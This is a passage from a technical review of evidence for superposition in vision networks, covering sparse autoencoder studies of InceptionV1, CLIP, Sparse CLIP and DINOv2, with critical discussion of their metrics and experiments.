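After the first three layers, each layer of InceptionV1 has several parallel branches with filters of different sizes, such as 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5, and concatenates their output channels. Earlier work had found that the branches specialize. Gorton, citing *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021), notes that the curve detectors in mixed3b are concentrated on the 5×5 branch. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill* digest, which summarizes that article online, all 30 curve-related features are in that branch, one of four.

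Gorton therefore expected each feature to stay within one branch. A small filter needs less computation than a large one, so the most efficient place for a feature would be the branch with the smallest filter that can detect it. If so, training an SAE on each branch separately would not miss anything. This is why the first experiments used only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

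Gorton later trained SAEs on all branches of mixed3b together, and the results contradicted this. For each atom, Gorton measured the share of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. The highest share was about 80 percent, some atoms had almost none, and many seemed to be spread over several branches. Curve detectors were still among the atoms most concentrated on the 5×5 branch, as the earlier work would predict.

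Gorton calls this "cross-branch superposition". The finding shows that features are distributed across branches, which is claim (b), but it doesn't by itself show that there are more features than channels. For instance, the branches have receptive fields of different sizes, so two of them might each contribute part of the evidence for one feature.

The finding implies that an SAE trained on a single branch can miss distinctions between features. Suppose two features have identical weights on the 5×5 branch, but one also has weight on the 3×3 branch and the other on the 1×1 branch. An SAE trained only on the 5×5 branch receives the same vector for both and has to merge them, while an SAE trained on the whole layer can give each its own atom. Gorton's first set of atoms therefore remains valid, but it leaves out features that can be told apart only by looking at several branches together.

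### Later layers of InceptionV1

The share of polysemantic units in InceptionV1 increases with depth, so SAEs should be more useful in later layers. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, the last of which contains the cat-and-car unit 4e:55. In response to Gorton's result, Bozoukov trained on whole layers, with an expansion factor of 16. Each SAE kept exactly 32 atoms active per activation vector and used the same weights to read and write each atom, which helps prevent atoms that never activate. Each SAE was trained on about a billion vectors, taken from the ten most active positions in each image.

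In mixed4a, the atoms with much of their weight on the 5×5 branch detected complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b and mixed4c, many of them responded to animals facing a particular way or standing in a particular part of the image. In mixed4d and mixed4e, they seemed specific to a species or a type of dog. Atoms for colours had a large share of their weight on the 1×1 branch of mixed4d, which fits Gorton's original idea, because a filter that sees a single position is enough to detect a colour.

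Bozoukov also traced connections between atoms by switching one off and looking for the largest change in the next layer. In one circuit, atoms for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b both feed an atom for animal faces in mixed4c. That atom then feeds three atoms in mixed4d, one for fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues found among units.

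The evidence for specialization is weaker than Bozoukov suggests. The animal-face atom in mixed4c has about 40 percent of its "total norm" on the 5×5 branch, and Bozoukov takes this to mean that it specializes there. But the norm is the length of the atom's weight vector, and the branches' shares of that length can add up to more than 100 percent. The 5×5 branch has 64 of the layer's 512 channels, so an atom spread evenly over all 512 would have a share of $\sqrt{64/512}$, or about 35 percent. For the same reason, scores between 0.4 and 0.6 for animal-part atoms in mixed4d do not mean that most of their weight is on the branch. These atoms are only somewhat more concentrated than an even spread, so they are further examples of features distributed across branches.

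Gorton also studied mixed5b, the last layer with branches, in a separate 2024 blog post. According to Bozoukov, Gorton found interpretable atoms behind polysemantic units and traced a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. Preliminary measurements in Gorton's first paper show that a small fraction of mixed5b atoms are highly concentrated on the 5×5 branch, while most are more distributed. The pattern in mixed4e looks more like the one in mixed3b. Gorton writes that mixed5b atoms represent higher-level content and are cleaner than those in mixed3b, but still don't divide into sharply separated families.

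Both authors worked on InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the last stage of a newer design, a ConvNeXt that classifies photographs of aircraft. Other convolutional networks have been studied in much less detail than InceptionV1.

### Estimating the number of effective features

An atom that is active on one image in a million adds as much to the size of a dictionary as an atom that is active on half of them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes a measure that gives more weight to atoms that do more. For each atom, the researchers add up its strengths $f_i(x)$ over all samples and divide by the total for all atoms. This gives the atom's share of the activity, $p_i$. They then calculate the number of effective features,

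$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and divide it by $m$, the number of units, to get $\psi = F/m$. They interpret $\psi$ above 1 as superposition. In a convolutional layer, every grid position is a sample.

$H$ is the Shannon entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal. For four atoms in a layer with two units, it gives the following results.

| Shares of the activity | Effective features, F | ψ |
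|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The measure has an advantage over counting mixed units when features are orthogonal but not aligned with the axes. If an SAE recovers two equally active, orthogonal features rotated 45 degrees from the axes, both units are mixed, but $F$ is 2 and $\psi$ is 1, which correctly indicates no superposition.

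However, $\psi$ can miss superposition that involves rare features. In the last row of the table, $\psi$ is below 1 although four atoms share two units. If all four are real features that a decoder can recover, the layer satisfies claim (c). The researchers give a similar example, in which a network has 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones because most are rarely active. Superposition also causes the least interference when features are sparse, so a low $\psi$ is not good evidence against superposition.

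The count can also be too high, because an SAE can split one feature into several narrower ones. The researchers tested for this by enlarging the dictionary on a synthetic logic task. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, $F$ levelled off, but with a weak one it kept growing. In toy networks that compress 20 features into 5 units, the SAE-based measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' own weights. The researchers conclude that the measure is better for comparing networks under the same settings than for counting the features in a single network.

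### Changing the width and the training

To find out why a network has a particular number of features, an experimenter can train the same architecture at several widths, or with and without a certain training method, and attribute a difference in that number to the change. Inspecting one trained network cannot show the cause, and comparing two existing networks is difficult because they usually differ in several ways, as ResNet-50 and VGG16 do.

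*Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes experiments of this kind with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to these examples. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They then trained an SAE with an expansion factor of 4 on each layer and calculated $F$.

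The effect of adversarial training depended on the difficulty of the task and the width of the network. When networks had to distinguish only two classes, it as much as doubled the number of effective features. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60 percent, with the largest reductions in early layers. Networks with a single convolutional layer of 8 channels lost effective features on every task, while those with 64 channels gained them even with ten classes.

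In ResNet-18, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in the early layers by up to half and increased it up to fourfold in the two deepest groups of layers. At a quarter of the normal width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared and the loss in the early layers shrank. The researchers conclude that a network with spare capacity gains features that help it resist attacks, while a network without it must lose some. This is plausible, but they did not check what the added features were. They also leave several patterns unexplained, including cases where mild adversarial training raised the feature count and stronger training lowered it.

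These experiments give causal evidence about the number of effective features, which inspecting a single network could not provide. They are weaker evidence on whether image networks are in superposition, because the results for images are ratios to the count before adversarial training. A count could double from 0.3 to 0.6 effective features per channel and still be below the threshold for superposition.

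For the deep layers of ResNet-18, the ratios suggest an upper limit on $F$ after ordinary training. $F$ cannot exceed the number of atoms, which was four times the number of channels, so if adversarial training quadrupled $F$ in a layer, the original $F$ was at most the number of channels. By this measure, that layer was not in superposition after ordinary training, though it may still have represented many rare features that contribute little to $F$.

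A related experiment with dropout shows why claims (b) and (c) need separate tests. Dropout switches off random units during training, which encourages a network to spread each feature over several units as a backup. In small networks trained on the logic task, dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. The researchers suggest that the backup copies took up space that other features could have used. Spreading features over more units may therefore reduce the total number of features.

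### Suppressing interference in small networks

If a network relies on superposition, making superposition harder should reduce its accuracy. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, using networks designed for phones and other small devices. Networks with fewer than about 1.5 million parameters have few units to spare, so they might be expected to gain the most from sharing units between features.

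The researchers inserted a function called SoLU into each block of the network and trained it from scratch. SoLU multiplies each unit's activation by its softmax, which is close to 1 for a unit much more active than the others and close to 0 for the rest:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

For the vector (4, 1, 0, 0), the result is about (3.68, 0.05, 0, 0). The weaker activation almost disappears, as would a small amount of interference. Layer normalization then rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread.

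Hollard and colleagues tested several kinds of block in otherwise identical networks. They mainly report results on CIFAR-10 and say that CIFAR-100 and ImageNet gave the same pattern. The table shows the approximate drop in accuracy with SoLU for each normalization.

| Block | Drop with batch normalization (%) | Drop with layer normalization (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck (MobileNetV2 and V3) | nearly 50 | 17 |
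| Sandglass (MobileNeXt) | 42 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 1 |

All three blocks filter each channel separately across neighbouring positions. An inverted bottleneck does this after expanding the vector to more channels, while the other two do it at the vector's original width. Hollard and colleagues conclude that filtering in the expanded space and using batch normalization both make a network depend on interference.

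SoLU also affects networks without superposition, because its effect depends on how features align with the axes. If two orthogonal features are rotated 45 degrees from the axes, SoLU distorts the balance between their two units whenever both features are present. If batch normalization encourages such rotations, as Bau and colleagues suspected, that could explain the large drops in the first column without any difference in the number of features. SoLU can also leave superposition in place. It turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into two smaller but equal values, which layer normalization scales back up, so a feature spread evenly over two units can survive.

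The researchers looked for more direct evidence by measuring the overlap between channels. They scaled each channel's activations to length one and calculated the dot products between channels, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical patterns. Training with SoLU hardly changed the overlap in ConvNeXt but increased it in MobileNetV3, where channels in the ordinary network had little overlap.

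This measure compares the activity of units, while superposition concerns the angles between feature directions. Two channels can have similar activity because both respond to dogs, and two features can overlap heavily in a layer whose channels are rarely active together. MobileNetV3's channels, for example, overlapped little to begin with, but it was among the networks that SoLU harmed most, and so supposedly among those most reliant on interference.

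Hollard and colleagues used these findings to design a block called NoDepth Bottleneck, which filters at the original width and uses layer normalization. On ImageNet, it outperformed MobileNetV2 and V3. It performed about as well as the older MobileNetV1 at very small sizes and better at larger ones. The block also uses a bypass to keep all the channels from its first expansion, so its accuracy could come from having more channels available rather than from reduced interference.

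## Sparse autoencoders on vision transformers

In a convolutional network, the natural place to train an SAE is on a layer's channels just after the ReLU. In a vision transformer, researchers can train one on the residual stream, on the hidden neurons of an MLP, or on the vector that an MLP adds to the stream. They can use the patch tokens, the CLS token or both. Most of the SAEs described below are trained on the residual stream, where comparisons between atoms and units are hardest to interpret.

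The residual stream has at most a weak privileged basis, so many of its coordinates would look mixed even without superposition. If SAE atoms look purer than coordinates, the SAE has found better directions, but a well-chosen set of orthogonal directions might look just as pure. A mixed MLP neuron is better evidence that a layer has too few neurons for its features, because MLP layers do have a privileged basis.

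### Mixed neurons in CLIP's MLP layers

An MLP neuron writes one fixed direction into the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. This contribution can reach the output directly or through later attention layers, which transform it. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied the route through attention, which they call the neuron's second-order effect. They used CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer transformer that splits images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

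"Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP" measures how much CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet drops when neurons' second-order effects, which reach the output through later attention heads, are removed. Only neurons in fairly late layers had a significant second-order effect, and each had one on less than 2 percent of the images. Features that matter this rarely can share neurons with little interference.

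Each neuron's effect also pointed in nearly the same direction for every image where the effect was large, even though attention heads treat the same contribution differently in different images. CLIP places images and captions in the same space, so the researchers could describe each neuron's direction with a short list of texts. The lists often combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. A neuron like this pushes the output towards both concepts when either is present, so other neurons have to offset the push towards the absent one.

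This is good evidence for claim (a) in a layer with a privileged basis, and it covers both what activates the neurons and how they affect the output. It doesn't give the number of features in the layer, so claim (c) remains open.

### From early examples to steering

Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas published some of the earliest SAE results on CLIP in 2024. Fry worked on the residual stream. Daujotas, in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, used the embedding, the vector that CLIP outputs for a whole image. The atoms included one for golden retrievers, one for image borders and one for images with two of something. Changing an atom's strength changed the picture that an image generator produced from the embedding.

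Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used such edits as a measurement. They trained SAEs on ImageNet for every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. Each dictionary has 49,152 atoms, an expansion factor of 64 over the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

To test an atom, they set its strength to a high value on all patches and let CLIP choose among 5,000 words for the image. Let $P_i(v)$ be the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before the change and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ the probability afterwards. The atom's steerability is the squared change, added up over the words and averaged over the images $I$:

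$$S = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \sum_v \left(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\right)^2$$

If the original probabilities are spread over many words and the atom moves all the probability equally to $n$ words, $S$ is about $n \cdot (1/n)^2 = 1/n$. Joseph and colleagues called an atom steerable if $S$ was above 0.1.

| Words that share the probability equally | Steerability |
|---|---|
| dragon | 1 |
| tree, forest | 0.5 |
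| carrot, organization | 0.5 |
| ten words connected with helicopters | 0.1 |

The score depends on how many words an atom promotes and ignores how they are related. The researchers acknowledge that an atom that promotes "carrot" and "organization" gets the same score as one that promotes two words for the same thing. Their vocabulary can also make a coherent atom look diffuse. One atom promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" with none of them dominant, and they suspect that the right word was missing from the list.

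They propose a second score to fix the blind spot. It measures how far each promoted word's vector is from the average vector of the vocabulary, weighted by the word's probability, but it does not compare the promoted words with each other. They justify the score for the case in which the word vectors have length one and average out to about zero. Every word is then at a distance of about 1 from the average, so every atom scores about 1.

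### Why atoms reach more words than units

Joseph and colleagues examined 12,000 atoms in the last layer and found that 1,322 of them, or 11 percent, were steerable. About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to one word. Across the deeper layers, 10 to 15 percent of atoms were steerable, as was a similar share of units.

Units and atoms differed in how many words they could steer CLIP to. In a 25 percent sample of each, 192 units could steer it to about 50 of the 5,000 words, and about 12,000 atoms could steer it to about 550. That is roughly one word for every four units and one for every 22 atoms. The larger vocabulary is useful for controlling the model, but most of the advantage could come from having 64 times as many directions to try. Steering with 12,000 random directions would be a fairer comparison.

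Steering CLIP to more than 768 words would not establish claim (c) either. CLIP's text encoder gives every word a vector, and a strong enough push towards that vector makes the word score highest. A researcher could therefore steer CLIP to a very large number of words by choosing suitable directions. The test also uses steering strengths far outside the normal range, at which the model may behave in ways it never does on photographs.

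Switching atoms off is a gentler test. In one task, CLIP had to recognize gender in a dataset of celebrity photographs, where gender is correlated with blond hair. The researchers removed the atoms that were more active on blond people. In the best layers, accuracy on the group that CLIP handled worst rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent. Removing units chosen in the same way never raised it above 78.9 percent, and removing random atoms made almost no difference. The reported percentages move in steps that correspond to a group of 180 photographs, so the gain amounts to six photographs, in the best of many combinations of layer and SAE. When the researchers allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4 percent, the best accuracy on the worst group was 86.7 percent with atoms removed and 80.6 percent with units removed.

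The largest effect was on typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on an image. Switching off 495 atoms associated with written text raised accuracy on one set of attacked images from 54 to 79 percent and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by only 0.7 points. This shows that the SAE can separate much of the effect of written words from the rest of the image, although it did not represent "text in the image" as a single atom.

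### How sparse the codes are

A dictionary is evidence of superposition only if it describes each vector with few atoms. The SAEs of Joseph and colleagues typically used 300 to 700 atoms per patch token (the L0), several times as many as comparable SAEs on the language model GPT-2. L0 was highest for patches near the centre of the image. The CLS token's code was sparse in the early layers and became denser around the middle of the network.

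Some of these codes are not sparse by any useful standard. With the weakest penalty, an SAE on the output of the fourth MLP explained 98 percent of the variance but used an average of 1,978 atoms for a vector with 768 entries. This good reconstruction is not evidence for or against superposition, because the 768 ordinary axes would reconstruct the vector perfectly with fewer numbers. With a penalty ten times as strong, explained variance fell to 78 percent and L0 to 417, which is still more than half the number of dimensions.

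Top-k SAEs enforce sparsity directly. With 64 atoms per token, they explained 68 to 83 percent of the variance in the residual stream, depending on the layer. This description is much more compact, but it does not show what the remaining 17 to 32 percent contains.

### Comparing atoms with units

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a score that takes weak activations into account. Most earlier scores look only at a unit's top images. The monosemanticity score instead compares all pairs of images in a large set and gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. With $a_n$ for the unit's activation on image $n$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ for the similarity of images $n$ and $m$, it can be written as

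$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a set contains two pictures of dogs, with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and a picture of a car, with a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. A unit that responds fully to the dogs and not to the car scores 0.9. If it also responds to the car at 0.2 of full strength, the score falls to 0.67. If it responds equally to all three, the score is 0.37. A test that used only the top two images would miss the weak response to the car.

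Pach and colleagues also built a benchmark from a large user study to check the score against human perception. However, a unit can score high because it is narrow. An atom for golden retrievers will score higher than one for dogs, although neither mixes unrelated features. Larger dictionaries tend to split broad categories into narrow ones, so a score that rises with dictionary size does not necessarily mean that the SAE is separating mixtures.

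*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) describes the results for CLIP's shared space of images and text as mixed. The atoms are more monosemantic and often match recognizable concepts, but many respond only to images or only to text. If one atom responds to pictures of dogs and another to the word "dog", counting atoms counts the same concept twice.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* also reports a smaller pilot, separate from the rating study described earlier, that compared 100 random atoms with 100 random units. An image generator produced four pictures that activated each one, and GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the four pictures shared a concept. Atoms averaged 2.90 and units 2.24. Success required a rating above 2.5, which 74 percent of atoms and 28 percent of units received.

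The ratings measure how clear a concept is in generated pictures. A unit that responds to two unrelated things could still get a high rating if all four generated pictures showed the same one, and a unit for a subtle texture could get a low rating. Only one person rated the pictures. In the main study, four people rated pictures made by the same method, and their average ratings ranged from 2.31 to 3.57. The network was also a convolutional version of DINOv3, a family of models trained on unlabeled images, rather than a vision transformer, and the atoms came from a transcoder, a variant of an SAE.

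### Explaining atoms by steering

All of these comparisons depend on a person or model recognizing what a set of pictures has in common. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) described atoms without such a set. They used vision-language models, in which an image encoder passes its output to a language model that can answer questions about the image. They gave the encoder a blank white image, added one atom's direction to the residual stream at every position, and asked the language model what the image showed.

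The tests used the encoders of two models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, with SAEs of 8,192 atoms. An image generator drew pictures from each explanation, and the explanation's score was how often such a picture activated the atom more than a random ImageNet photograph did, with chance at 50 percent. For comparison, the same language models wrote explanations from the five images that most activated each atom, with a heatmap showing where the atom was active. A hybrid method used those images while also steering the encoder.

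| Source of the explanation | Gemma 3 (%) | InternVL3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 67.5 | 65.5 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 79.1 | 77.5 |
| Both | 83.8 | 83.3 |

Explanations based on steering alone were worse than those based on top-activating images. Steering with random directions of the same length produced much worse explanations, so the explanations depend on the atom. Larger language models also produced better explanations.

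Steering avoids a known problem with top images, which is that an explanation can name a prominent animal when the atom responds to the background. One atom's top images led to the explanation "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, tangled branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 atoms for which the two methods' explanations differed most in how well they matched the active parts of the image. For InternVL3, explanations from heatmaps named an animal in 125 cases where steering had named the background. An atom for branches could therefore look polysemantic if its top images showed birds, squirrels and monkeys. Steering can also hide polysemanticity, because the language model may produce a single description for a direction that mixes two things.

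Some atoms remain hard to explain with any method. Of the 7,690 atoms that were ever active in Gemma 3's middle layer, only about 5,000 had an explanation that passed two modest thresholds. Joseph and colleagues found atoms in CLIP that, when steered, spread probability over hundreds or even thousands of words. Limiting the number of active atoms does not solve this. The transcoder in the DINOv3 pilot kept only 64 atoms at each position, and 26 percent of the atoms tested still fell below the threshold for a clear concept. One atom from that study responded weakly to tennis courts and strongly to tennis balls. The two are related, but the example shows that an atom's meaning can change with how strongly it is active, just as a unit's can.

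These atoms could be mixtures that the SAE failed to separate, or features that people have no word for. They weaken the assumption that every atom is one feature, and make any feature count that relies on it less reliable.

### When reconstructions replace the activations

If an SAE finds the directions that CLIP uses, CLIP should work almost as well with the SAE's reconstruction as with the original vector. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, replaced the CLS token in the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 with its reconstruction. Accuracy fell from 61.1 to 58.2 percent on CIFAR-100, from 51.8 to 48.1 percent on photographs of 200 bird species, and from 56.6 to 36.3 percent on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. The reconstruction therefore leaves out some information that CLIP uses. Unfamiliar images cannot explain the losses, because the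 SAEs were trained on unlabeled images from the same datasets.

Other scores look far better but can be uninformative. In the tables of Joseph and colleagues, replacing the residual stream at any layer with its reconstruction from 64 atoms left the model's loss, a measure of its error, at 6.762, for a score of 100 percent. Setting the vectors to zero raised the loss only to 6.908, the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to each of 1,000 classes. By this measure the intact model was barely better than a uniform guess, so the loss had little room to rise and the test could not detect much damage. The intact model's loss was probably this high because the calculation left out the large factor by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarities.

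Some reconstructions even give the model a lower loss than its original activations do. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the CLS token with its reconstruction in all layers of CLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose marginally, from 63.96 to 64.05 percent. It rose to 66.8 percent when they replaced only the last layer's token and multiplied the strengths of the active atoms by 1.5. Both replacements lowered accuracy on the other two datasets.

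It is tempting to conclude that the SAE removes interference, which would support claim (d). The same paper points to a simpler explanation. Its main method, called VS2, keeps the original vector $x$ and adds a multiple of the change that results from amplifying the active atoms. If $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $b$ the SAE's fixed offset and $\gamma$ the amplification, that change is

$$(\gamma - 1) \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i = (\gamma - 1)(\hat{x} - b)$$

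Adding $\lambda$ times this change to $x$, and writing $\alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$, gives

$$x + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha(\hat{x} - x)$$

The last term is the SAE's error. The middle term pushes the vector away from $b$, which is close to the average activation vector, and so exaggerates whatever distinguishes the image from a typical one. If the reconstruction were perfect, the last term would be zero and the formula would no longer contain the atoms, so anyone who knew the average vector could make the same change without an SAE.

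VS2 raised accuracy on all three datasets, by between 0.9 and 4.1 points, but those gains do not show that individual atoms match CLIP's features. The same could be true when an ordinary reconstruction lowers the loss. A reconstruction can change how far vectors lie from the average, and an SAE trained on ImageNet may also favour directions that help with ImageNet's categories. A researcher would have to rule out both effects before attributing the improvement to less interference.

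In another experiment, Chatzoudis and colleagues found images similar to each test image. They used the correct labels of these images to strengthen the atoms typical of one group and weaken those typical of the others. This raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 by 21.4 points. The same procedure without an SAE, using differences between average CLIP embeddings, raised it by 20.2 points and did better than the SAE version on Tiny ImageNet, so most of the benefit came from the labelled images.

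### Training CLIP to be sparse

SAEs describe a model that has already learned a dense code, in which most entries are active for every image. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether CLIP needs such a code. They trained CLIP models from scratch, widening the final embedding from 768 to 55,296 units and applying a ReLU so that no unit could be negative. They did not add a sparsity penalty, but only 0.66 percent of the units, or about 365, were active at a time in the trained model.

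The sparsity probably follows from CLIP's training, which raises an image's similarity to its own caption and lowers its similarity to other captions. The cosine similarity of two vectors without negative entries is at least 0, and it equals 0 only if the vectors have no active unit in common. Keeping many unrelated images and captions apart therefore requires many units, most of them inactive. In small trial runs, adding the ReLU without widening the embedding lowered accuracy, and widening it without the ReLU brought no benefit and left every unit active.

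The table compares a large sparse model with a dense model that Qin and colleagues used as the baseline. Higher values are better in every row.

| Test | Dense (%) | Sparse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six general classification sets | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Average of six fine-grained sets | 80.4 | 81.0 |
| Classifying marked objects in a scene | 53.3 | 55.5 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 |
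| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 |

The sparse model is about as good at classification and somewhat worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because it concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. The wider embedding adds 14 percent to the image encoder's parameters, and the researchers could not tell whether the gains came from sparsity or from the extra parameters.

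The sparse models' units were clearer than the atoms of existing CLIP SAEs, according to the paper's measure of how similar a unit's images are. Most of the sparse models' units responded to both images and text. One responded to dog roses and to rose hips, which look quite different. That unit is better described as multifaceted than as polysemantic, because a rose hip is the fruit of a rose.

CLIP's final embedding can evidently be sparse without much loss of accuracy, so classification does not require a dense embedding. The network may still need superposition, because the layers before the final embedding use ordinary dense vectors. A linear map turns a vector of 768 numbers into 55,296 values, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The same kind of decoder recovered three features from two dimensions in the triangle example. If more than 768 of the 55,296 units represent different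 features, and the decoder recovers each of them accurately, then the 768-dimensional vector holds those features in superposition.

Sparse CLIP has an advantage over an SAE as evidence of superposition, because the model's own training shaped the decoder and the model's answers depend on it. In one test, more than 88 percent of the 55,296 units were active on some images. Many could still be near-duplicates or blends of one another, and Qin and colleagues did not measure how many independent features the units represent. They also caution that findings about their sparse models do not transfer directly to existing dense ones.

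## The geometry of learned features in DINOv2

Most SAE studies of CLIP examined atoms one at a time. The angles between all the atoms in a dictionary also provide evidence, because superposition roughly predicts them. If a layer represents many more features than it has dimensions, an accurate dictionary should have many more atoms than dimensions and use only a few of them for each token. The atoms should also be nearly orthogonal, so that they interfere little when several are active. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) called this set of predictions the linear representation hypothesis and compared it with a large dictionary for DINOv2.

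### The arrangement with the least overlap

Mutual coherence measures how far a dictionary is from orthogonal. For atoms $d_i$ of length one, it is the largest absolute dot product between any two of them:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

Coherence is 0 if all the atoms are orthogonal and 1 if any two are identical or exactly opposite. A Grassmannian frame is the arrangement with the lowest possible coherence for a given number of atoms and dimensions. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane are a small example, with a coherence of 0.5.

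For 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, the lower bound on coherence given earlier is about 0.036. No known formula gives the best arrangement at this size, so Fel and colleagues searched for a good arrangement numerically. After six hours on a GPU, they reached a coherence of 0.066, so no two atoms were less than about 86 degrees apart.

Random directions are a second benchmark. Their typical overlap is also about 0.036. But 32,000 atoms form 512 million pairs, and the largest overlap among that many random pairs is likely to be about 0.2. The two benchmarks therefore differ mainly in their most extreme pairs. Since a single duplicated atom would raise the coherence to 1, Fel and colleagues compared the whole distribution of dot products.

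### A dictionary of 32,000 atoms

The study used the base-sized DINOv2 with register tokens, which turns each image into 261 vectors of 768 numbers: 256 patch tokens, a CLS token and four register tokens. It trained a BatchTopK SAE with 32,000 atoms on 1.4 million ImageNet images, with an average of 8 atoms active per token. Each atom had to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, a constraint meant to give similar dictionaries in repeated training runs. The reconstructions explained more than 88 percent of the variance.

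To see what the atoms are useful for, the researchers trained linear readouts for three tasks and measured how much each atom contributed to the outputs. For segmentation, which divides an image into objects, the 50 most important atoms all responded along object outlines. The atoms important for estimating depth fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and to changes in the amount of fine detail. Several hundred atoms were active only on register tokens, and those the researchers inspected responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur.

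Classification relied partly on atoms that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts. One of the most important atoms for recognizing rabbits is active across the image except on the rabbit. It becomes inactive when the researchers mask the rabbit, so it does not simply detect background. A map of where an atom is active can therefore give the wrong idea of what the atom represents.

### What matches the prediction

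The dictionary has about 42 times as many atoms as dimensions, and most pairs of atoms are only weakly correlated. Each token uses very few atoms, far fewer than in the CLIP SAEs that used hundreds per token.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose both the number of atoms and the number active per token, so only the accuracy of the reconstruction depended on the data. Their constraint on the atoms may also have made it easier to reconstruct each token from a few atoms, because an average of many similar activation vectors can describe a typical token almost by itself, even if it mixes several features that usually occur together.

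The atoms are spread over many coordinates, with Hoyer scores only slightly above those of random directions. This only weakly supports claim (b), because DINOv2's token vectors come from a residual stream.

### Where the dictionary departs from it

The atoms overlap more than random directions do. Most pairs are close to orthogonal, but a noticeable minority form tight clusters. Training thus moved the dictionary away from a Grassmannian frame. The atoms are also unevenly spread over the 768 dimensions. The dictionary's singular values, which measure how strongly the atoms extend along each of a set of orthogonal directions, fall off quickly, while those of the two benchmarks are much more even.

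Fel and colleagues suggest that the atoms overlap because DINOv2's activations vary much more along some directions than others. An SAE that minimizes squared error will place more atoms where the variation is large, and requiring the atoms to be averages of activation vectors could strengthen this effect. Neither benchmark accounts for this uneven variation. Random directions with the same uneven variation as the activations would be a fairer comparison, because any overlap beyond theirs could not come from the variation alone.

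Superposition also does not require the evenly spaced directions of a Grassmannian frame, which are a natural optimum when all features are equally important and occur independently. Real features differ in importance, and two features that never occur together can overlap without interfering much. The extra coherence is therefore stronger evidence against the idealized geometry than against claim (c).

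Fel and colleagues found a small but significant number of pairs of near-opposite atoms, including one for white and black shirts and one for vertical and horizontal lines. These pairs are compatible with superposition, since the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also stored features in opposed pairs. But they can also make a count of features too high. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so it needs two atoms to describe a single property that runs from dark to light. If the network uses that property as one signed feature, the two atoms occupy one dimension and there is no superposition.

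If the model limits interference, atoms that are often active together should overlap little, since their overlap would cause frequent errors. Fel and colleagues started from a different idea, that concepts used together might lie close together. They compared how often each pair of atoms was active together with the pair's dot product and found a correlation of 0.28, so one measure accounts for only 8 percent of the variation in the other. The positive correlation does not clearly contradict the prediction from interference because, as the researchers point out, methods that reconstruct activations by adding atoms may produce a positive relationship automatically.

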